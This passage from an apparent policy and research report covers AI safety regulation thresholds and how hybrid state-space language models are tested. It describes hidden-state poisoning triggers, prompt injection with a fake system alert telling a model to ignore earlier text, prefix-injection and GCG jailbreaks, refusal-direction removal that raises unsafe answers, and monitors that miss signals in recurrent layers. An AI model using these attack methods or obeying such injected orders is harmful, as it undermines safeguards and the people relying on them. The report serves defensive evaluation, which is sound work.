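The computation used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because NVIDIA doesn't give the number of steps. Each step used 8,192 answers of up to 64,000 tokens. If writing each token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, NVIDIA would have needed more than 14,000 steps to reach 10²⁵ operations, even if every answer were the maximum length. That seems unlikely, even with more than ten teacher models to train.

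Generating the synthetic data could add more. About 6.2 trillion of Ultra's pre-training tokens were synthetic web text. If a model with 30 billion active parameters wrote all of it, that would take roughly another 3.7 × 10²³ operations, or 6% of the estimate. NVIDIA probably trained on some of this text more than once, which would lower the figure, but using a larger model to write it would raise the figure.

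Failed runs add further uncertainty to the estimate. Ultra's training became unstable at around 8 trillion tokens and again at around 16 trillion, and each time NVIDIA went back to an earlier copy of the model. NVIDIA also cut the planned length to 20 trillion tokens. The estimate would have been 8.3 × 10²⁴ at 25 trillion tokens, a length NVIDIA tried out after the second failure.

Ultra is therefore probably under the European threshold, though by less than a factor of two. A successor trained on the same number of tokens would cross it with about 84 billion active parameters.

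### What the laws require

| Law | Compute threshold | Main duty above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Disclose how the developer handles catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 |

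None of the four hybrids in the compute table reaches a threshold. Ultra's compute is two-thirds of the European threshold and under 7% of the American ones.

Only the European law directly requires developers to test a model's dangerous capabilities. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. So Ultra's compute doesn't guarantee that it stays outside the rules.

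California's *SB 53* mainly requires disclosure. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework covering its frontier models and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. A smaller developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must publish a transparency report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, which the committee describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it does very little, although few would want to make that public.

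California had considered a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to create and carry out a full safety and security protocol. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

Under the July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a more demanding bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside organisations would assess the frameworks and risk controls of very large frontier developers. This would address a weakness in SB 53 by having someone other than the developer judge whether the testing was adequate. But the bill is aimed at the largest developers, so it would probably not affect a model like Zamba2.

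### Who has signed what

Developers have also made voluntary promises, which can apply to models too small for the laws to cover. Companies that sign the main set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agree to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including how they will assess their models and when they would decide not to release one.

The UK government announced the first 16 signatories, including IBM, Microsoft and TII, at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024. MLex (2025) reported that NVIDIA and MiniMax joined in February 2025, along with Magic and 01.AI. That brought the total to 20. AI21 and Zyphra aren't on the list.

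Signing was the easier part. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has kept track of who went on to publish a framework. In an early tally, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, TII and MiniMax had published nothing, and IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025. Microsoft and NVIDIA are there, but IBM, TII and MiniMax are still missing. (G42, which is on the list, is also from Abu Dhabi but is a separate organisation from TII.)

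The other voluntary commitment is the EU's code of practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Framework on METR's December 2025 list | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | May 2024 | No | Signed |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Yes | Signed |
| TII | May 2024 | No | Not listed |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | Yes | Not listed |
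| MiniMax | February 2025 | No | Not listed |
| AI21 | Not listed | No | Not listed |
| Zyphra | Not listed | No | Not listed |

IBM's signature on the code has a limited effect on Granite. The code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Granite 4.0 H-Small is at about an eighth of the compute threshold, so it almost certainly falls outside that chapter. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover a much wider range of models.

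A company that hasn't signed the code still has to obey the AI Act if it offers its models in Europe, but it has to show compliance in some other way.

### The two published frameworks

#### Microsoft

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, covers three kinds of capability: help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft first checks how its most capable models perform on general benchmarks, such as those for scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the results suggest that a model may be approaching a dangerous level in one of the three capabilities, the company tests that capability directly.

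This is a sensible way to limit expensive tests, but it means a small model may never get one. Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, with 3.8 billion parameters, was never among Microsoft's most capable models. The company's safety statements about it describe red-teaming and benchmarks for the Phi family but no assessment under this framework.

#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA published its framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), in August 2025, four months before Nemotron 3 Nano. It names four hazards that frontier models might present: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. It lists WMDP among the available tests, promises expert red-teaming, and describes NVIDIA's garak scanner as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release". So NVIDIA probably ran garak on the Nemotron hybrids, though it hasn't published the scores with its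 main results.

Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks. They suggest adapting others, for instance by using a chemistry benchmark to test whether a model can generate toxic compounds.

It is hard to tell whether any of this applies to Nemotron. Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA has no frontier models in development. They define a frontier model as one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Under this definition, a model that only comes close to the best existing models is not a frontier model, however dangerous those models are.

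NVIDIA uses the word "frontier" more freely when it describes its products. NVIDIA (2026) calls Ultra "frontier-scale" on the model's page and recommends it for high-stakes analysis. In another announcement, NVIDIA says its Nemotron Coalition will develop open frontier models, including one that will underpin Nemotron 4. Either the August 2025 statement is out of date or the company uses "frontier" in two different senses.

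The framework's risk classes may matter more than the definition. NVIDIA scores each product from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score sets its class. A "wide variety of distinct capabilities" puts a model in class 4, which requires a detailed risk assessment and a business leader's approval. A wide variety of undefined capabilities, or autonomy without user approval, puts it in class 5, where an independent committee must approve the assessment.

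Ultra is a general-purpose model that NVIDIA promotes for long-running autonomous work, so it seems to belong in at least class 4, and class 5 is easy to argue for. But the framework doesn't name any Nemotron model, and the benchmark table on Ultra's page doesn't include a risk class or a dangerous-capability score.

#### A risk score without a death toll

For a detailed assessment, NVIDIA scores each hazard with this formula:

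risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and the other four quantities from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, start faster or are harder to detect and predict. The result lies between 1 and 64.

The formula has no term for how many people a hazard would harm. A fault that deletes one customer's files gets the same severity score as an attack that kills thousands if both are permanent and instantaneous. This is a serious gap in a framework for catastrophic risks, though it may be tolerable for comparing everyday products. In their worked example, Simkin and colleagues give disinformation an initial risk of 49, which no combination of the permitted values can produce (the nearest is 48). The example is only a template, but the error suggests that nobody calculated the score with the formula.

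Several of NVIDIA's safeguards also depend on keeping control of the model. These include limiting how often people can use it, checking customers' identities, blocking the use of NVIDIA's own software for retraining that strips out refusals, and withdrawing the model from the market. None of these works on a copy already downloaded, and NVIDIA released Ultra's weights under an open licence. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk in a downloadable model. For the Nemotron hybrids, safety therefore depends mostly on the assessment before release.

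### Outside evaluations

The best example of an external capability test on a hybrid is the British cyber test of Kimi K3, a model outside the main families. The test shows that testers can evaluate a very large hybrid before its weights are public, and that a weak result can count in the developer's favour.

There is less evidence for the main hybrid families. Concordia AI's summary gives no separate scores for MiniMax's two hybrids, and IBM doesn't coordinate with governments on testing Granite after release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in 2025, but those are transformers.

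Evaluators have limited time and tend to choose models that are prominent or politically sensitive, so it isn't surprising that they would test DeepSeek before Falcon-H1. They may also have tested some of these hybrids privately, since governments don't publish everything they find.

### Do models behind the frontier need testing?

The defence that an attacker could use another open model can be made for larger hybrids as well as for Zamba2. It is hardest to make for Ultra, because Ultra is the most capable of the NVIDIA hybrids. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Ultra first among open-weight models from US developers but below the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

 

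The defence is strong for Granite 4.0 H-Small, Falcon-H1 and the smaller models, because much stronger open models were available within months of their release.

The argument has three weaknesses when applied to Ultra. First, it depends on someone having tested the stronger models. If DeepSeek V4 Pro could substantially help someone make a pathogen, a model slightly below it might be able to as well. Ultra's lower ranking would then show only that it added little to an existing danger, not that it is safe.

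An overall ranking can also hide the abilities that matter. In NVIDIA's own comparison, Ultra is far behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro on research-level physics (3.1 against 14.0), almost level on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (87.0 against 87.8), and ahead on command-line work (56.4 against 49.2). It knows fewer facts, but it also invents far fewer answers when it doesn't know something, which could matter to a person following a laboratory procedure.

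Speed is the weakness most closely tied to the hybrid design. NVIDIA reports that Ultra writes up to 5.9 times as much text per chip as GLM-5.1 when the answers are long. If an attacker can check automatically whether a break-in attempt has worked, a faster model can make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. A stronger model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A weaker model that succeeds 2% of the time but gets 59 attempts for the same money has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁹).

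These success rates are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks a skill the task requires will keep failing. NVIDIA also ran Ultra on its own software and the other models on vLLM, which may exaggerate the difference in speed. Still, a cheaper model can be more useful to an attacker than its single-attempt score suggests.

#### Is compute a good way to decide?

Training compute is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It is also hard to manipulate, whereas a developer can make a model look weak on a capability test by not trying very hard.

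The 6 × parameters × tokens estimate misses a lot as a measure of capability, though. NVIDIA fine-tuned Ultra partly on mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2, so Ultra benefited from computation used to train another company's model, none of which the estimate includes.

A law based on training compute also does not count the computation a model uses when it runs. NVIDIA had Ultra write 128 attempts at each of a set of olympiad-level proofs, then check and refine them over several rounds. Its score rose from 77 out of 210 after the first round to 173 at the end with no further training, so such a law would treat the model the same way at either score.

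Simkin and colleagues similarly argue that use, capabilities and autonomy indicate risk better than compute does. If NVIDIA accepts its own argument, the fact that Ultra falls below the legal thresholds is a weak reason to omit the tests, because NVIDIA's criteria seem to place the model in one of the two highest risk classes.

A reasonable policy would match the cost of the test to the model. Every developer in the table, including Zyphra, could afford to run WMDP on a base model and publish the score. A low score would be fairly good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon. A score close to those of the strongest models would justify then removing the model's refusals and paying experts to find out what it can do.

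## Whether tests built on transformers miss failures specific to hybrids

WMDP, a multiple-choice test, works on a hybrid without changes because its answers are right or wrong whatever the architecture. Some failures might appear only under conditions that standard tests don't create. The most plausible one is that the recurrent layers overwrite an operator's early instruction, which attention layers could still look up.

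Researchers have shown that short phrases can make a pure Mamba model lose some information from earlier in its input. The evidence on hybrids is weaker, and most of it comes from comparing models that differ in training as well as architecture.

### How new text can erase old text

At every token, a state-space layer multiplies its old state by a factor below one. The old state fades slowly if the factor stays close to one, but with a factor of 0.5, less than 0.1% of it remains after ten tokens. Mamba computes the factor from the current token, so whoever writes the text has some influence over what the layer forgets. The layer keeps no copy of its old state, so it can't recover what it loses.

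*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker exploits this. It proves that enough tokens with small factors will make the newest input outweigh whatever remains of the old state. The proof also covers Mamba-2, where each head has a single factor, so one small value shrinks the head's entire state. However, an attacker would have to achieve this in many heads at once.

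The proof alone doesn't show a practical danger. The factors are always below one, so any text will erase old memory if it is long enough. The danger depends on whether a short phrase can do the same.

In Mamba-2.8B, a small pure state-space model, six tokens nearly erased the first layer's memory of the passage before them. The layer's state after reading the passage and the six tokens was almost identical to its state after reading the tokens alone (a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction). But erasing one layer's memory evidently doesn't erase the whole model's, since most of the token strings optimised against the first layer harmed the model's answers less than ordinary phrases did.

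Attention layers don't lose text this way, because new tokens can't change the keys and values already in the cache. New text can still reduce how much a transformer uses earlier text, because a passage that gets a lot of attention leaves less for everything else.

### Retrieval after a trigger phrase

To measure forgetting, the Ghent team built a benchmark called RoBench-25 from the abstracts of 120 machine-learning papers, with two true-or-false questions about each. The model reads one abstract, then a short trigger phrase, then up to six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions. The score corrects for guessing:

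score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0 if the result is negative

A model that gets 75% of the questions right therefore scores 0.5. The table gives results without a trigger and with each of seven triggers. The team wrote all seven as readable phrases, without access to the models' internals.

| Model | Type | No trigger | Lowest and highest with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 0.242 | 0.017 to 0.200 |
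| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983 to 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | State-space | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

(For the last two models, the prompts included a reminder to remember the first abstract.)

Mamba-2.8B's score fell by 62% on average, while neither transformer showed a comparable fall. The percentage makes the effect look larger than it is, because Mamba's accuracy dropped from about 62% to 55% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The loss is still probably real, since Le Mercier and colleagues found that five of the seven triggers had a statistically significant effect.

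An instruction to forget also doesn't fully explain the model's drop in accuracy. In a separate experiment, a phrase stating that the earlier content had been deleted lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points, and an almost identical phrase stating that the content had been kept lowered it by 5.4 points.

Jamba-1.7-Mini did almost perfectly with every trigger. Its attention layers may have recovered information that the Mamba layers lost, or the Mamba layers may never have lost it. But the prompts were short, with seven abstracts totaling about 1,800 tokens, while Jamba's customers use it for documents a hundred times as long.

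Nemotron 3 Nano's results are harder to interpret. Its score was slightly higher with six of the seven triggers than with no trigger, which suggests that something other than memory was affecting the answers. The team had forced the model to reply "True" or "False" immediately, without its usual reasoning, and this may have made its answers erratic. The seventh trigger, a fake system alert ordering the model to ignore everything above it, cut accuracy from about 95% to 84%. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but the model could have been obeying the order with its memory intact.

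#### A scoring fault

The fake alert also exposed a problem with the scoring. One common method of separating a model's answer from its prompt removed the first letter of the answer, turning "True" into "rue". Mamba-2.8B scored 0% with this method, although its actual accuracy was 59.7%. The method also removed the first letter from Llama's and SmolLM3's answers, so state-space layers did not cause the fault.

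The team corrected the main results, but the fault seems to account for a correlation that the paper still uses to explain how the attack works. Le Mercier and colleagues report that the size of the output from Mamba's 29th block, just after the trigger, predicts the retrieval score with a correlation of −0.97. For prompts with the reminder, the published numbers give that correlation if the fake alert scores zero, but with the corrected score it is only about −0.1. Without the fake alert it is −0.94, so the pattern may hold for the other triggers, though only seven data points remain.

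### Prompt injection

The Ghent team's other main experiment, on prompt injection, is closer to a real attack. It uses a public benchmark in which the user asks for one task, such as judging whether a review is positive, and the text contains a hidden instruction to do another. The score measures how well the model performs the attacker's task, so lower is better.

| Added before the hidden instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
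|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Formatting characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| An order to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| An imitation of a finished answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All of the above | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

Combining all the additions raised attack success by 0.253 for Jamba and 0.107 for the smaller Llama, but lowered it by 0.107 for the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues regard this as evidence that the attack exploits Jamba's Mamba layers, because the combined additions resemble the triggers that made Mamba-2.8B forget.

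Whatever the cause, a company that uses AI21's Jamba to read documents from strangers should assume that the model will often follow instructions hidden in them.

### Is the architecture to blame?

The two Llama models are both transformers, yet their results differ by 0.214 (one rose by 0.107 and the other fell by 0.107). Jamba's rise differs from the smaller Llama's by only 0.146. So factors other than architecture can produce a larger gap than the one the study attributes to the Mamba layers.

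The individual rows of the table weaken the claim further. The imitation answer multiplied attack success by 1.455 for Jamba and by 1.463 for Llama-3.3-70B, which has no recurrent layers. Jamba's absolute increase was larger because its starting score was higher. Formatting characters and instructions to ignore earlier text raised success by nearly the same ratios for Jamba and the smaller Llama. Jamba differs noticeably from the smaller Llama only on the imitation answer, where the larger Llama is closer to Jamba.

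The drop in attack success against the larger Llama under the combined attack also has a simpler explanation than an intact memory. The Ghent team acknowledges that the drop comes from the order to ignore earlier text, which by itself cut success from 0.272 to 0.142. The model has probably learned to distrust such orders. Results like this aren't unusual. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that three systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers to attack prompts than to the plain versions of the same requests.

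Similar phrases left Jamba's retrieval scores on the abstracts almost perfect, so it also isn't clear that memory loss caused the rise in prompt injection. The team analyzed internal activity in Mamba-2.8B, not Jamba, so that analysis can't settle the question.

One trigger, which contained an end-of-text marker, did reduce Jamba's retrieval score to zero. The marker separates unrelated documents in training data, so any model might learn that the text before it has no bearing on the text after it. Pythia, a transformer, also fell to zero, but it had started so close to zero that this means little. Llama and SmolLM3 withstood the trigger, and the marker didn't hurt Nemotron 3 Nano. Le Mercier and colleagues don't count this trigger as evidence of a weakness specific to recurrent layers.

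#### Why a matched pair would be better

Jamba and Llama came from different companies, which used different data and safety training. A single test setting can also change results by more than the gaps in the table. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked seven transformers while changing only an ordinary system message that gave the model a personality. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 58% for one combination of model and attack, and fell from 54% to 2% for another. So a test of two unrelated models under one system message can't reveal much about their layers.

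Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B are the best-matched models in the Ghent study because they have the same size and training data. But neither is a hybrid or was trained to follow instructions, and Pythia scored so low without a trigger that its score could hardly fall further. SmolLM3's perfect score, on the other hand, could hide a small weakness. The Ghent team knew of no instruction-trained Mamba model of similar size to compare with SmolLM3.

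IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro and H-Micro would make a better comparison. A tester would give both models the same plain and attacked prompts, then calculate:

(hybrid's rise under attack) − (transformer's rise under attack)

This removes any difference that existed without the attack. With 1,000 prompts in each of the four conditions and success rates near 50%, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the test could detect an extra rise of 6 or 7 points in the hybrid. IBM has published safety scores for both models, but not this comparison.

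The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid also make a good comparison. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that the two models were trained on identical data in the last two stages of post-training, instruction tuning and DPO. DPO had surprisingly different effects on them. Both scored 6.7 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before DPO, but afterward Olmo 3 scored 23.5 and Olmo Hybrid 10.1. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, the hybrid gained more than the transformer did.

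Enkrypt AI used DPO to teach Jamba to refuse, so a similar gap could appear in refusals. The Olmo team's published comparisons of the two post-trained models cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and chat, but not safety.

### Jailbreaks and refusals

Outside studies of ordinary jailbreaks show no clear pattern by architecture. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested transformers, recurrent models and the hybrid Zamba2-7B. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered unsafely, first as plain requests and then under prefix injection, an attack that tries to make the model begin its answer by agreeing.

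| Model | Type | Plain request | Prefix injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 26.5% | 98.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | 10.5% | 98.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Other recurrent | 3.0% | 47.5% |
| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid | 8.9% | 31.7% |

Under attack, the hybrid did far better than one transformer and slightly worse than the other. These results are also useful because Zyphra published no safety scores for Zamba2. The model refuses most plain harmful requests, but nearly a third of the prefix-injection attempts succeeded.

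Bosco and Srinivasan also ran a standard attack, greedy coordinate gradient, on the state-space model Falcon-Mamba. They computed the attack strings through the model's own recurrence instead of borrowing them from a transformer. The attack succeeded on 22% of prompts, compared with 41% for Mistral-7B. Differences in the models' training could easily explain the gap, but the experiment shows that a developer can adapt this test to recurrent layers.

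#### Where refusals happen inside the model

Some safety tools read or change a model's internal activity. Researchers have found a "refusal direction" in transformers. This pattern of activity differs between harmful and harmless requests and largely controls whether the model refuses. Bosco and Srinivasan found the same pattern in every type of model they studied. A detector trained on Llama could recognise harmful prompts in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2 after a simple rotation to align the models' internal coordinates.

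The tools still need some adaptation. In Zamba2, removing the refusal direction from the output of the Mamba layers raised unsafe answers from 8.9% to 93.3%, while removing a random direction from the same layers raised them to 22.8%. Removing the refusal direction from the output of the attention blocks raised them only to 16.7%. A tool that monitored only the attention blocks, as one designed for a transformer might, could miss most of what controls this hybrid's refusals.

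A detector on Zamba2's Mamba layers flagged every harmless prompt wrapped in a jailbreak template, even after the researchers added such prompts to its training data. Adding them fixed the problem in the detectors on the transformers and on Zamba2's attention blocks.

Refusals in transformers may not depend mainly on attention either. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying some of the weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe one. Copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, restored far more refusals than copying the attention layers. In one pair of models, copying the feed-forward layers produced 17 to 27 refusals per set of 30 harmful prompts, although the altered model also refused some harmless ones. Most hybrids keep feed-forward layers, which may help explain why they answer short harmful questions so much like transformers do.

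The Zamba2 result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because copying weights shows where training stored a behaviour, while removing a direction shows where the signal passes through. Zamba2 also has many more Mamba layers than attention blocks, so removing the signal from all the Mamba layers is a bigger intervention than removing it from all the attention blocks.

### Long documents without an attacker

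In the closest thing to a matched comparison, a hybrid did better than a transformer on long documents, which it probably wouldn't have done if its recurrent layers forgot important text in normal use. Merrill and colleagues tested Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid on RULER, the retrieval benchmark that NVIDIA also uses. With the same method of extending the models to long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and the transformer 70.9. With a different method, the hybrid reached 85.0. The transformer was ahead only on short texts of about 4,000 tokens.

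Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a window of recent text, so this isn't quite a comparison with full attention. A transformer whose layers all attend to the whole document might have beaten the hybrid.

The team's wider comparison shows how much the attention layers matter. At 64,000 tokens, the pure state-space model Falcon-Mamba scored 0.0, while the hybrids Falcon-H1 and Nemotron 3 Nano scored 77.2 and 85.9. The models were trained very differently, but a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that what makes a pure Mamba model forget will also make a hybrid forget.

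Pure Mamba models may also miss important text for a reason unrelated to how much they can store. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models needed to remember only one entry, but they still did badly as the phone book grew longer. Marking the right entry with a single word next to it more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

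The researchers traced the problem to timing. Each layer sets how strongly to store a token using only what earlier layers have computed about it. Without the marker, it took nearly ten layers for the model's internal activity to clearly identify the needed entry, and several more for the storage settings to reflect this. By then the text had already passed through some of the layers that should have stored it. When the researchers replaced the storage settings for just the ten digits of the phone number with those from the marked version, accuracy rose almost to the marked level.

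An operator's rule has the same structure as the phone-book task because the rule comes first and the model has to recognise the text it applies to many pages later. In a hybrid, the attention layers can fetch the rule directly and might pass that information on to the recurrent layers in time. Yarden and colleagues didn't test any hybrids, so this is a guess, but it gives testers a specific failure to look for.

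#### Rounding errors

A related worry is that small rounding errors could build up in the hidden state as a model reads. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that these errors don't grow exponentially in Mamba or Mamba-2. This is because the factor below one that makes the layers forget old text also shrinks old errors. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, proves a similar limit for small changes to the input of a much simpler state-space classifier.

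Halloran and colleagues found little difference in how lower numerical precision affected Mamba, a state-space model, and Pythia, a transformer. Switching from 32-bit numbers to one 16-bit format changed scores on the knowledge test MMLU by 0.10 points on average for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia. With another 16-bit format, the changes were 0.48 and 0.41.

These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out the problems that the Olmo team and NVIDIA had with precision. Errors that don't grow can still be large enough to change an answer, and compressing below 16 bits introduces larger errors. None of these studies measured whether a compressed hybrid refuses less often than the original.

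### Detecting trigger phrases

In *CLASP*, the same Ghent researchers propose a defence that scans a document before the main model reads it (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026). A small Mamba model processes the text, and a classifier looks for the unusual internal activity that trigger phrases cause.

The team tested it on 2,483 résumés, with copies containing trigger phrases or harmless phrases of similar form. Its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 99.3%. The average fell to 91.6% on types of trigger absent from its training data. However, a third of the test documents contained triggers. If only one résumé in a thousand did, false alarms would outnumber real detections even at a low false-alarm rate.

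The detector handles about 1,000 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a résumé, but a million-token document would take about 16 minutes. It examines the text and never tests the model that will process it, so its accuracy isn't evidence that hybrids are especially vulnerable.

### What an adapted suite would contain

Most of an adapted test suite would be the ordinary one. Content-safety benchmarks, text-based red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests all work on a hybrid, and dropping them in favour of something more exotic would be a mistake. A developer would need to add a few things:

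- A transformer trained on the same data, or at least a public matched pair with a similar design.
- Attacks optimised on the hybrid itself, including some aimed at the hidden state. Each trigger phrase needs a harmless phrase of the same length and form as a control, since extra text alone can change a model's answers.
- Long-document tests of whether the model obeys an early rule, run a second time with the rule repeated just before the final request. If the model obeys only the repeated version, it has probably lost track of the rule. If it disobeys both, the safety training is a likelier culprit.
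- Refusal tests on the compressed version that customers will run, at the precision used for its hidden state, and with several ordinary system messages.
- Internal monitors that read the recurrent layers as well as the attention layers, with a check for false alarms on harmless prompts.
- A manual check of the raw answers whenever a score collapses, because a missing first letter can look exactly like total amnesia.

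Little of this requires new research. Building a matched transformer is the expensive part, but IBM and the Allen Institute have already released theirs.

AI21, IBM, NVIDIA, MiniMax, TII, Zyphra and Microsoft have not published a suite like this in the reports and model cards for their hybrids. NVIDIA came closest with its search for jailbreaks on Nemotron 3 Super, but gave no success rates. The most directly usable component is RoBench-25. The Ghent team, which is outside these companies, has released its questions and code, so any of these developers could run it on their next hybrid.
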